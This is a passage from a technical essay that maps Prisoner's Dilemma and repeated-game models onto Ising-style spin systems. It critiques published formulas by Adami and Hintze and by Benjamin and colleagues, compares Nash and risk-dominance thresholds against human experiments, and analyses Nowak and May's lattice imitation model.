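This is negative whenever P − S is less than (T − R)/3. Mixed links then have more weight than any other links, and at low noise the chain settles into alternating cooperators and defectors, so half the players cooperate. With T = 5, R = 3 and S = 0, the threshold is P = 2/3, so lowering P from 1 to 0.5 crosses it. If the field is counted twice, the exponent is β(P − S), which is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the alternating pattern is never favoured.

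The factor of two comes from the two-player case. Sarkar and Benjamin write the energy of two spins as −J(s₁s₂ + s₂s₁) − h(s₁ + s₂), which counts their single link twice. They match a player's payoff to that player's share of the energy, −Js₁s₂ − hs₁. The share has the correct J and h, but flipping the first spin also changes the second spin's share, which contains the same coupling term. The coupling therefore contributes twice as much to the change in total energy as to the change in the first player's share, whereas the logit rule requires the change in the total to equal the player's gain.

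In a student essay, *Understanding Emergence of Cooperation using tools from Thermodynamics*, Ralegankar (2018) concludes that Sarkar and Benjamin's method is equivalent to using a potential. However, the coupling in the essay's printed potential is twice as large as it should be. In the running example, this potential rises by 2.5 when one of two cooperators defects, but it should rise by 2 to match the player's gain of T − R.

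The published formula is also wrong for the ring Ralegankar describes, in which each player's payoff depends only on the neighbour to the right. This arrangement reduces the field to h, but it also removes the left neighbour's influence on the player's choice, which the formula keeps. At β = 1, a player in this one-sided game cooperates with probability 27% if the right-hand neighbour defects and 12% if that neighbour cooperates. The population's rate ρ must then satisfy ρ = 0.12ρ + 0.27(1 − ρ), which gives 23%. The gap between the game's actual rate and the formula's is much wider at β = 5, where no player cooperates with a probability above 0.7% but the formula gives 7%.

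The formula is exact if the coupling applies once per neighbour and the field only once per player. For example, cooperating might reduce a player's payoff by the same amount however many neighbours they have. This game differs from playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour. At P = 0.5, a player with two defecting neighbours would gain 0.25 by cooperating, so defection would no longer always be best. The lecture notes *Thermodynamical behaviour in evolutionary games* use the more usual convention, in which a player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from games with all neighbours.

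### Maximising everybody's payoff

Sarkar and Benjamin were responding to Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, who had already used a transfer matrix to solve the donation game on a ring. Adami and Hintze, of Michigan State University, pay each player according to the player's own choice and that of the next player round the ring. They add up these payoffs to get an energy for the whole population. With r = b − c, the benefit of cooperation minus its cost, their result is

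m = −tanh(βr/2)

We can derive this without matrices. Each cooperator loses c and gives another player b, so the total payoff is r times the number of cooperators. Adami and Hintze weight each arrangement by exp(−β × total payoff), so each cooperator multiplies the weight by exp(−βr), independently of the others. The probability that a player cooperates is therefore exp(−βr)/(1 + exp(−βr)), which gives the formula above.

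Sarkar and Benjamin object that this fails at both ends of the range of r. They keep b fixed at 5 and use their own formula, which for the donation game is m = tanh(β(r − b)/2), or −tanh(βc/2). At β = 1 the two formulas give these cooperation rates:

| | Adami and Hintze | Sarkar and Benjamin |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0, so cooperating costs 5 | 50% | 0.7% |
| r = b = 5, so cooperating is free | 0.7% | 50% |

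If the cost of cooperating, c, is zero, players have no reason to prefer either choice, so half should cooperate. If c is 5, nearly all should defect. The objection is sound, and counting both neighbours doesn't weaken it. The formula becomes −tanh(βc), which still gives 50% cooperation when c is zero and even less cooperation than before when c is 5.

The minus sign in Adami and Hintze's formula is a separate problem. A payoff has to change sign to become an energy, and Adami and Hintze note that subtracting each payoff from the largest possible payoff does this. They then leave the payoffs unchanged, arguing that the subtraction "only adds a global constant", but it also reverses the sign. Correcting the weights to exp(+β × total payoff) gives m = +tanh(βr/2), and most players cooperate whenever b exceeds c.

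Ralegankar noticed the missing sign change in 2018. In their appendix, Benjamin and Sarkar blame the neglect of neighbours' choices, but their examples also show the sign error. In games where everybody should choose the option with the highest payoff, the method predicts that at zero noise they choose the one with the lowest. *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit* (Benjamin and Sarkar, 2019) repeats the criticism and cites the 2018 *Physical Review E* version of Adami and Hintze's paper. *Game susceptibility, Correlation and Payoff capacity as a measure of Cooperative behaviour* (Benjamin and Tah, 2024) applies the same method with the plus sign.

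Each of the two mistakes makes the other somewhat harder to notice. The minus sign makes defectors the majority, as they should be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but for the wrong reason: it favours arrangements with a low total payoff. The plus sign favours arrangements with a high total payoff, but selfish players don't try to maximise the total. A cooperator's neighbour receives b, which raises the total payoff but gives the cooperator no reason to cooperate. With the running payoffs and β = 1, weighting each arrangement on the chain by its total payoff would make 90% of players cooperate, compared with 10% when each player considers only their own payoff.

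Adami and Hintze explain this distinction well when they turn to the public goods game. Each contributor in a group of three pays 1 into a pot, and the pot is multiplied by some factor g and shared equally. A contribution of 1 adds g to the group's total payoff, so maximising the total favours contributing once g exceeds 1. But the contributor gets back only g/3, so a selfish player should contribute only if g exceeds 3. For that player they derive

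m = tanh(β(g/3 − 1)/2)

Here they do convert payoffs to energies with the right sign. They tested the formula by simulating 1,024 players on a ring, with two million updates in each run and 100 runs for each value of g. Contributors became the majority at g = 3, and the simulated results were close to the formula across the whole curve.

Ralegankar calls the method faulty and its agreement with the simulation surprising. The agreement is less surprising given that a player gains g/3 − 1 by contributing, whatever the neighbours do. The paper describes players as adopting a competitor's strategy, but the simulation compares a player's payoff with what the same player would earn from the other strategy, so it uses the logit rule. Each player therefore acts independently, and the formula is the logit rule for one player.

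The same method fails when the neighbours' choices matter. For a general two-player game, it gives each of the four outcomes a weight of exp(β × the player's own payoff), as if the player could choose the neighbour's move as well. In the running example with β = 1, this makes the neighbour cooperate 98% of the time, because a cooperating neighbour raises the player's payoff. Ralegankar points out that as the noise goes to zero, the player's average payoff approaches T, which is impossible if everybody defects. The method therefore gives the wrong payoffs in that limit, even though it gives the correct fraction of defectors.

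Adami and Hintze also add punishment to the public goods game by letting players pay to fine those who do not contribute. Fines lower the value of g at which contributing becomes the majority choice. The cost of imposing them does not appear in the formula for m. Contributors and non-contributors pay the same cost if they punish, so it cancels in the comparison between contributing and not contributing. Adami and Hintze's simulations again agreed with these results.

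### Comparing three methods with a simulation

Benjamin and Tah compared Sarkar and Benjamin's method with the two versions of Adami and Hintze's. They call the first Nash equilibrium mapping. Aggregate selection is the version that maximises everybody's total payoff, and Darwinian selection is the version that maximises one player's payoff. In the donation game, the formulas are:

| Method | What it maximises | m in the donation game |
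|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium mapping | Each player's own payoff | −tanh(βc/2) |
| Darwinian selection | One player's payoff | −tanh(βc/2) |
| Aggregate selection | Total payoff | +tanh(βr/2) |

Nash equilibrium mapping and Darwinian selection agree whenever R + P = T + S, because J is then zero and the neighbour's choice has no effect on the player's. In the running example, R + P is 4 and T + S is 5, and the two methods differ. At β = 1, the mapping gives 28% cooperation and Darwinian selection gives 12%. Neither is correct, because players who face one neighbour at a time would cooperate 23% of the time.

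The comparison used simulations of 1,000 players with about a million updates. It covered the hawk-dove game and a two-player public goods game, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma. Benjamin and Tah report that Nash equilibrium mapping agreed well with the simulations in both games. Aggregate selection did badly in the public goods game, where its formula for m does not depend on the cost of contributing. Darwinian selection did well on most measures in the public goods game but badly in the hawk-dove game.

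This is weaker support for the mapping than it seems. J is zero in the public goods game, so players decide independently and any method that gets one player's incentives right will match the simulation. The hawk-dove game is a more demanding test because its J is non-zero. But each update in the simulation uses the payoff against only one neighbour, so the field enters once, as it does in the formula. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the formula works for players who play both neighbours. For the running example at β = 1, the same simulation should settle at 23% cooperation, while the formula gives 28%.

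Benjamin and Tah look at more than the number of cooperators. Their measures have direct counterparts in physics:

| Measure | What it describes | Counterpart in a magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Game susceptibility | How fast m changes with a payoff | Magnetic susceptibility |
| Game correlation | How often two players a given distance apart make the same choice | Spin correlation |
| Average payoff | What a typical player earns | Energy, with the sign reversed |
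| Payoff capacity | How strongly the average payoff responds to noise | Heat capacity |

Susceptibility shows where a small change in payoffs has the most effect. In their public goods game, this is where contributing and not contributing are equally good. Far from that point, nearly everybody already makes the same choice, so a slightly larger reward has little effect.

Correlation measures whether players' choices depend on each other. If J is zero, the choices are independent, and the average product of two players' spins is m². In the running example with both neighbours counted and β = 1, neighbours differ slightly more often than independent players would. The correlation changes sign and shrinks by a factor of about 15 with each further step along the chain, so players only three or four places apart are practically independent.

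The paper concludes that average payoff and payoff capacity are the best indicators of cooperation. This is doubtful for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Nash equilibrium mapping calculates both from the payoff table with the column averages removed. In that table, mutual defection gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, so a rise in the average payoff could mean less cooperation. Benjamin and Dash acknowledge that the mapping preserves the Nash equilibrium but not the outcome that is best for both players.

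### A minority of cooperators, but no transition

Benjamin and Sarkar conclude in 2018 that cooperation emerges "even in the thermodynamic limit", the physicists' term for an infinitely large system. In 2019 they describe the result as a finite minority of cooperators that researchers had previously believed would not exist. Such a minority does exist on the chain, but it depends little on population size. In the running example, logit players in an isolated pair cooperate 23% of the time at β = 1. Players on an infinite chain cooperate only 10% of the time, because a player who cooperates loses payoff in two games instead of one. In the donation game, a player on an infinite chain behaves exactly like a player on a short one.

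Noise sustains these cooperators. When β is large, nearly all of them are isolated players with a defector on each side, and their share of the population is about exp(−2β(P − S)). In the running example at β = 5, that is one player in 22,000. Increasing R or lowering T hardly changes this share, because an isolated cooperator has no cooperating neighbour with whom to earn R. P and S still matter because they determine how much payoff a player loses by mistakenly cooperating between two defectors.

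The chain also has no phase transition at any noise above zero. The magnetisation m could change suddenly only if λ₊ and λ₋ became equal, but their difference is 2 exp(βJ) times the square root of a quantity that is always positive. The magnetisation therefore changes smoothly with every payoff.

Several of these papers nevertheless use "phase transition" for the point where m passes through zero and one strategy replaces the other as the majority choice. Adami and Hintze describe the change at g = 3 this way and suggest that the three-player groups avoid Léon van Hove's theorem, which rules out phase transitions in one-dimensional systems with short-range interactions. But their formula for m is smooth at g = 3 for any finite β, so it does not conflict with the theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even this change of majority cannot happen. Sarkar and Benjamin's formula would require P to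 be less than R + S − T, which is impossible because R + S − T is less than S and P is greater than S. Counting the field twice does not change this condition.

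## Repeated encounters between the same players

Among logit players, cooperators stay in the minority on any network, because a Prisoner's Dilemma always produces a negative field. That limit holds for players who choose between cooperating and defecting. Players who expect to meet the same partner again can instead choose between rules for responding to that partner. The payoffs of two such rules need not form a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the payoffs in each round do.

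### Reciprocity and its strategies

Direct reciprocity means cooperating with partners who have cooperated in earlier rounds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980 with two computer tournaments, in which submitted strategies played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, count 14 participants in the first tournament and 62 entries in the second. Matches in the second tournament continued to another round with probability 0.99654, for an average of 289 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both times. It can never outscore its partner, because it defects only after the partner has, but it did well with many different partners.

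Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are the other two well-known reciprocal strategies. All three start by cooperating, and they differ mainly in how they treat a defection:

| Strategy | Rule after the first round | Two such players after one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the partner's last move | Take turns defecting |
| Grim trigger | Defect forever once the partner has defected | Both end up defecting for good |
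| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate if both made the same move last time, otherwise defect | Both defect once, then cooperate again |

The third strategy is called win-stay, lose-shift because it amounts to repeating a move that earned T or R and changing one that earned P or S. It recovers from mistakes better than the others, but a permanent defector can exploit it. In the running example, the defector alternates between 5 and 1. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, always defecting is the better reply to win-stay, lose-shift, however likely the game is to continue. On networks, *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) finds that frequent errors erode the advantage of repetition.

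Theory alone cannot settle which strategies will prevail, because a repeated game can have many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if the game is likely enough to continue, any average payoffs per round that two players could obtain through some pattern of moves can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as both get more than P. Each player keeps to the pattern because the other threatens to defect forever after any departure. In the running example, steady cooperation and taking turns exploiting each other can both be equilibria, and permanent defection still is one.

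### One payoff table for a whole relationship

Let w be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another will follow. A game then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and a player who earns R in every round can expect a total of R/(1 − w). (Economists also use w as a discount factor on future payoffs, which leads to the same sums.)

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. When a tit-for-tat player meets a permanent defector, the first round pays S to one and T to the other, and every later round pays P to both. The expected totals for one player are:

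| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | R/(1 − w) | S + wP/(1 − w) |
| Always defect | T + wP/(1 − w) | P/(1 − w) |

At w = 0.75, for example, the top row is 12 and 3, and the bottom row is 8 and 4. Tit-for-tat is now the better reply to tit-for-tat, while defection is still the better reply to defection.

In general, tit-for-tat is the better reply to itself if R/(1 − w) exceeds T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

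w > (T − R)/(T − P)

which is 0.5 in the running example. Defecting gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round, so it breaks even when the players can expect exactly one later round, as they can at w = 0.5. Below this Nash threshold, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the table. Above it there are two equilibria.

Grim trigger against a permanent defector produces the same table, since both strategies cooperate once and then defect. The threshold of 0.5 is enough to deter every possible deviation against grim trigger, but not against tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates again after its partner does, so the partner can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. This earns more than steady cooperation when w is below 2/3. Between 0.5 and 2/3, tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium only if the sole alternative is to always defect.

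### How repetition turns the field positive

The spin translation works for any table with two strategies. Let spin up now stand for tit-for-tat and spin down for always defecting. Putting the four totals into the earlier formulas gives

h = [(R − P)/(1 − w) − T + S]/4

J = [(R + P − 2wP)/(1 − w) − T − S]/4

At w = 0 these are the field and coupling of the one-round game. As w rises, the reward for sustained cooperation counts for more and more, while T and S enter only once:

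| w | Tit-for-tat's advantage against tit-for-tat | Its advantage against a defector | J | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 16 | −1 | 4.25 | 3.75 |

The coupling turns positive at w = 1/3, after which players have some incentive to match their neighbours. Past the Nash threshold the table is a stag hunt. The field is still negative there, and it reaches zero only at

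w = 1 − (R − P)/(T − S)

which is 0.6 in the running example. Beyond this point the field is positive.

A strategy is risk-dominant, in the sense of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, if it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Tit-for-tat's average advantage over defection against such a partner is 2h, so it is risk-dominant exactly when the field is positive, which happens when w is above 0.6. At w = 0.55, for instance, tit-for-tat earns 0.44 points more than defection against another tit-for-tat player but 1 point less against a defector. It is therefore the better choice if the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, but not if the chances are even.

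The risk-dominance threshold depends on the sucker's payoff S. Lowering S from 0 to −5 raises this threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. The Nash threshold stays at 0.5, because a player who is certain of meeting tit-for-tat never receives S.

The even chance matters on a chain because a player at the border between a run of tit-for-tat players and a run of defectors has one neighbour of each kind. This is equivalent to having a partner who plays each strategy half the time. If h is positive, the player tends to choose tit-for-tat, and the border moves towards the defectors. The border moves the other way if h is negative.

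At w = 0.6, repetition gives the Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example J = 0.5 and h = 0, the same values as the stag hunt that matched Onsager's magnet. Onsager's solution requires h = 0, so it applies here. Logit players on a square lattice who choose between tit-for-tat and permanent defection would therefore have a true phase transition at a noise of about 1.13.

However, the magnetisation m now counts strategies, and a tit-for-tat player does not always cooperate. On a chain at w = 0.6 with β = 1, half the players use tit-for-tat. About 37% of neighbouring pairs consist of two tit-for-tat players, who always cooperate with each other. Another 27% are mixed pairs, in which only the tit-for-tat player cooperates, and only in the first round. About 42% of all moves are therefore cooperative.

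### A thousand simulated players on a ring

Tah and Benjamin (2024), in *Selection pressure/Noise driven cooperative behaviour in the thermodynamic limit of repeated games*, put payoff tables of this kind into the chain magnetisation formula and compare the results with a simulation. As in their comparison of three methods, 1,000 simulated players on a ring make a million updates in total, each in response to only one neighbour.

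The printed decision rule is to switch if 1/(1 + exp(βΔE)) exceeds 0.5, where ΔE is the payoff the player would lose by switching. Taken literally, this rule has no noise, because the condition holds whenever switching would raise the player's payoff, at any value of β. The reported results do depend on β, so the program presumably compares the expression with a random number rather than with 0.5.

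The paper covers five pairings, with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0:

| Pairing | Result as the reward R rises |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and always defect | Players switch to tit-for-tat |
| Grim trigger and always defect | Players switch to grim trigger |
| Grim trigger and a version that defects in the last round | Most players choose the last-round defector throughout |
| Win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-tat | Players switch to win-stay, lose-shift near R = 2 |
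| Win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger | Players choose grim trigger throughout |

The first two pairings have identical tables. For these, Tah and Benjamin derive the Nash condition w > (T − R)/(T − P) and report that the population switches at this threshold, but only one of the two switches they report matches it. With R = 3, the condition gives w = 0.5, but their figure shows the switch at w = 0.6, where the field is zero. With w fixed at 0.9 and R varying, they report the switch at R = 1.4, which is the Nash value, while the field is zero at R = 1.5.

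In the formula, m always has the same sign as h, so it changes sign exactly where h does. At w = 0.55 and β = 5, fewer than one player in a thousand would use tit-for-tat, although it passes the Nash test. Because each player has two neighbours, the field must be counted twice, which makes the change steeper but does not alter where it happens. The simulation should change at the same point. A simulated player who faces one neighbour at a time chooses tit-for-tat with one probability if the neighbour uses it and with another if the neighbour defects. At w = 0.6 and β = 1, these probabilities are 73% and 27%. They add up to 100%, so the population splits evenly.

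The confusion may come from how this line of work describes the translation. Benjamin and Dash describe it as mapping the game's Nash equilibrium to that of the spins, which is unambiguous when there is only one equilibrium. A stag hunt has two, and the translation preserves both. The Boltzmann distribution then favours the equilibrium with the higher potential, which for two strategies is the risk-dominant one.

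Tah and Benjamin also conclude that tit-for-tat needs at least three rounds to prevail. They get this by rounding up 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, the average number of rounds at the risk-dominance threshold. The Nash criterion in their text would give exactly two.

In the pairing with last-round defection, all rounds but the last are the same for both strategies and cancel out, which leaves J = −0.25 and h = −0.75 whatever the number of rounds. Players thus face the one-round dilemma again, and the last-round defector always has the advantage. But to defect in the last round, a player must know which round it is, and a constant continuation probability rules that out. The paper avoids this problem by treating 1/(1 − w) as a fixed number of rounds known in advance. However, Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found significantly more cooperation in games with a random end than in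 games with a known end and the same expected length.

### A jump that needs zero noise

The abstract of Tah and Benjamin's paper announces a first-order phase transition, which is a transition where m jumps from one value to another. The text qualifies this: the jump occurs in the limit of zero noise, and with noise the change is smooth, as it must be on a chain. These are the shares of tit-for-tat players in the running example, with the field counted twice:

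| | w = 0.55 | w = 0.599 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.601 | w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 25% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 91% |
| β = 5 | Under 0.1% | 1.2% | 50% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

Positive coupling makes the slope in the bottom row so steep that it would look like a jump on a graph. At w = 0.6 and β = 5, borders between the two strategies are rare, and each strategy occupies runs of about 150 players. A tiny field acts on a whole run at once, so it can shift nearly the entire population to one strategy. The runs grow longer as the noise falls, but they become infinite only at zero noise.

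On a square lattice, by contrast, runs of unlimited size exist when noise is above zero but below Onsager's threshold, and moving w slowly through the point where h = 0 would produce a real jump. Tah and Benjamin name the two-dimensional model as a possible next step.

### The trouble with win-stay, lose-shift

The remaining two pairings use Tah and Benjamin's unusual version of win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates for three rounds and then defects in the fourth to check whether this gives a higher payoff. The standard strategy has no such test, so without mistakes it would cooperate forever with tit-for-tat, with grim trigger and with itself. All four entries of the table would then equal R/(1 − w), J and h would both be zero, and players would choose between the two strategies at random. Any other result for these pairings therefore comes from the scheduled defection.

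Against tit-for-tat, the tester enters a three-round cycle in which it earns T, then P, then S. Two testers defect together in round four, earn P once and go back to cooperating. At w = 0.99, the resulting coupling changes sign near R = 2.0, where the paper reports a transition. At R = 1.5 the coupling is about −25, so players have a very strong incentive to choose the strategy that their neighbours do not. The two strategies therefore alternate along the ring, and this almost perfect order makes m zero, as random choice would. Tah and Benjamin instead interpret m = 0 below the transition as random choice by players who have little to gain.

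Above R = 2, players want to match each other. The field is positive at first, which favours win-stay, lose-shift, and changes sign at R = 4.35. Above that value, the formula predicts that nearly all players use tit-for-tat, but in the simulation they all use win-stay, lose-shift. The paper's summary table also contradicts the formula, listing win-stay, lose-shift for every R above 2 at zero noise. Tah and Benjamin suggest that their assumptions about the strategy, or too few updates, could explain the formula's mismatch with the simulation.

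The simulation may plausibly have failed to follow the formula because it ran for too few updates. At R = 4.5, a player who fails to match the neighbour loses about 248 points, whereas the field has shrunk to −0.04. Simulated players therefore almost always copy the neighbour they face, so such a slight preference has almost no chance to spread in 1,000 revisions per player. This does not explain why the simulation ended up at the opposite extreme, and the ten million updates that the paper proposes might not be enough to find out.

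Grim trigger responds to the test in round four by defecting forever. At w = 0.99 and R = 3, the field is about −61, and the population again ends up with the risk-dominant strategy, grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift is also an equilibrium at these values, because it earns 2 points more than grim trigger against another tester.

### Which threshold people follow

Experiments with people can distinguish the two thresholds, because in some games cooperation is an equilibrium without being risk-dominant. In the usual method, which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978, a random draw after each round determines whether the same pair will play another, and both players know the odds. In their experiment, raising w from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. But each person played one repeated game under each condition, against a programmed opponent,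 and had little chance to learn.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people that chance. They recruited 266 New York University undergraduates, who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games over computers and changed partners at random after every game. The payoffs in points were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with a reward of 32, 40 or 48. The continuation probability was 0.5 or 0.75. There were three sessions for each of the six combinations. The field in this table comes from the formula above:

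| w | R | Nash threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Field h | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −6 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 2 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −2.5 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 5.5 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 13.5 | 85% |

Two of the six combinations, a reward of 40 at w = 0.5 and a reward of 32 at w = 0.75, pass the Nash test but fail the risk-dominance test. Their cooperation rates, 19% and 26%, are closer to the rate for the combination that fails both tests than to the rates for most of those that pass both. The gap widens as players gain experience. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the cooperation rate fell from 31% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 22% in those that began a hundred rounds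 later. Over the same interval, the rate fell from 29% to 5.5% where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was both an equilibrium and risk-dominant.

The 2016 survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. About two-thirds of the choices come from their own papers, but they report that the main results hold without that data. By the fifteenth repeated game, cooperation is 36 percentage points higher where it is an equilibrium than where it is not. Splitting the same data by risk dominance gives a difference of 43 points. The more telling result is that a larger loss from cooperating with a defector reduces cooperation, which the Nash threshold cannot account for because it does not contain S.

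Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied this payoff in an experiment with 200 participants and nine combinations. They had derived the stricter threshold from a set of axioms, and it predicted cooperation well in their data. In one of their games, the Nash threshold was 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold was 0.9, because a cooperator who met a defector lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained. Cooperation was an equilibrium in this game because w was 0.75, well above the Nash threshold, but very few people cooperated.

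In a 2015 experiment that the survey reports, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to specify a complete plan for the repeated game. The payoffs put the Nash threshold at 0.72 and the other threshold at 0.82. The share of participants who chose to always defect was 53% at w = 0.5, 47% at w = 0.75 and 14% at w = 0.9. It fell only slightly when w crossed the Nash threshold, though 0.75 is just above it, and much more when w crossed the other.

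Passing the risk-dominance test does not guarantee high cooperation. In three of the nine 2011 sessions where cooperation passed the test, people cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Cooperation also passes in two of the survey's games with w = 0.875. In the first round of their seventh game, 86% of people cooperated when meeting a defector caused small losses, but only about a third did when the losses were large.

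Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore prefer a graded measure, the size of defection's basin of attraction. This is the lowest probability of meeting a cooperative partner at which cooperating becomes worthwhile. It is 5% and 35% in the two games just mentioned. In spin terms, the measure is (1 − h/J)/2 when the coupling J is positive and larger than the field h. It equals one half at zero field, where risk dominance begins, and falls as the field grows relative to the coupling. Across the survey's data, a smaller basin for defection goes with more cooperation, especially once the basin is below one half.

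Uncertainty about the partner does not fully explain these results. *Cooperation to the Fullest Extent Possible?* reports an experiment with a modified game in which cooperating carries no extra strategic risk, yet fewer than half of the choices were cooperative. Talking beforehand also matters. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different threshold for players who can communicate and finds that it predicts their behaviour where the two usual thresholds do not.

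Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the uncertainty by having people play against a computer they knew was using grim trigger. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, so the best policy was to cooperate whenever w exceeded 0.5 and defect otherwise. In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 repeated games, with w between 0.1 and 0.7. The students' first-round cooperation rose from 10% at the lowest value to 76% at the highest. Using the survey's estimates, Duffy and colleagues calculate that cooperation among experienced people playing each other would rise only from 16% to 63% over the same range. Knowing the partner's strategy seems to bring people closer to the Nash threshold, though the main experiment included no values of w between 0.5 and 0.57, where the two criteria would disagree for these payoffs.

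Even so, only two students and one online worker made the best choice in every round. More than half of each group cooperated at w = 0.4, where defecting gives a higher payoff, and 52% of the students cooperated at least once after setting off the computer's permanent punishment. First-round mistakes were most common at w = 0.33 and 0.4, below the threshold, where a wrong choice reduces the payoff relatively little. The logit rule produces a similar pattern of errors, but the fit is imperfect because people made the fewest mistakes at w = 0.1, although mistakes at w = 0.7 would have reduced their payoff more.

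The survey also helps show which pairings of strategies are worth translating into spins. In 15 of 17 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, most of the strategies that experimenters have identified are always defecting, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift is never common. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, argues that players instead use a strategy that cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and otherwise chooses at random. Dal Bó and Fréchette dispute this because five fixed strategies exactly fit 84% of play in experienced players' games of two or more rounds.

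Players' behavior depends on their past games, whereas the Boltzmann distribution does not depend on history. In the survey's data, a player whose last partner cooperated in the first round is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of the next game. If the previous game lasted 15 rounds rather than five, the chance rises by about 6 points. Groups with identical payoffs can therefore diverge in how often they cooperate, as several of the 2011 sessions did.

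## Imitation on a lattice: how clusters of cooperators survive

Cooperation can also survive among players without memory if they copy neighbours who are doing well. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed this in 1992 with a simulation simple enough that one can predict much of its behaviour by counting neighbours. Copying can raise cooperation well above the one-half limit that applies to logit players. The size of the increase depends heavily on seemingly minor details of the model, such as whether all players move at once and whether they also play against themselves.

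### Counting payoffs at an edge and a corner

Nowak and May put one player on each square of a large board and used the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T above 1. Each player has eight neighbours, on the squares a chess king could reach in one move. After each round, every player compares its total payoff with its neighbours' and adopts the strategy of the highest scorer. All players update at the same time, and only the starting arrangement is random.

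In most of Nowak and May's runs, players also played against themselves, which gives a cooperator one extra point and a defector nothing. Nowak leaves out self-play in *Spatial Games*, which makes the counting easier.

Suppose cooperators fill the top half of the board and defectors the bottom half, with a straight edge between them:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
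| Cooperator behind the edge | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on the edge | 5 | 5 |
| Defector on the edge | 3 | 3T |
| Defector behind the edge | 0 | 0 |

A defector on the edge sees cooperators with 5 points and other defectors with 3T, so it switches to cooperation if T < 5/3. A cooperator on the edge also sees the row behind it, where everybody earns 8, so it defects only if 3T > 8. Between T = 5/3 and T = 8/3, the edge does not move.

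Corners are better places for defectors. At the corner of a large square of defectors, the corner player has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. The cooperators around it can all see someone who earns 8, so they start to defect only when T is above 8/5. The corner defector, for its part, sees a cooperator on the diagonal who earns 7, and gives up defecting if T is below 7/5. Together these conditions give:

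| Temptation T | Straight edge | Corner of a block of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7/5 | Cooperators advance | Cooperators advance |
| 7/5 to 8/5 | Cooperators advance | No change |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | Cooperators advance | Defectors advance |
| 5/3 to 8/3 | No change | Defectors advance |

Between 8/5 and 5/3 each strategy can invade the other. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up without settling down, and Nowak finds that from most starting arrangements about 30% of players end up cooperating. Below 8/5 cooperators usually dominate and above 5/3 defectors do, but the final numbers depend on the starting arrangement. If players also play against themselves, each cooperator earns one more point and the range of mutual invasion moves to between 9/5 and 2. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein derived critical values of this kind analytically and confirmed those Nowak and May had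 found by simulation.

The same counting explains smaller patterns. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, more than anyone nearby, so all eight neighbours copy it. The new defectors then have each other as neighbours. If T is below 6/5, all eight earn less than some neighbouring cooperator and switch back to cooperating in the next round. A line of defectors one player thick is more durable. Each defector in it earns 6T. When T is above 4/3, this exceeds 8, and the line widens to three players and then shrinks again. Nowak's simulation at T = 1.35 shows this pulsing.

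A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears in one round, so cooperators can spread only from a group. A square of four cooperators grows if T is below 3/2. One group of ten, which Nowak calls a walker, keeps its shape and moves across a board of defectors when T is between 3/2 and 5/3. If two walkers collide, the cooperators can start to spread.

### The patterns that survive high temptation

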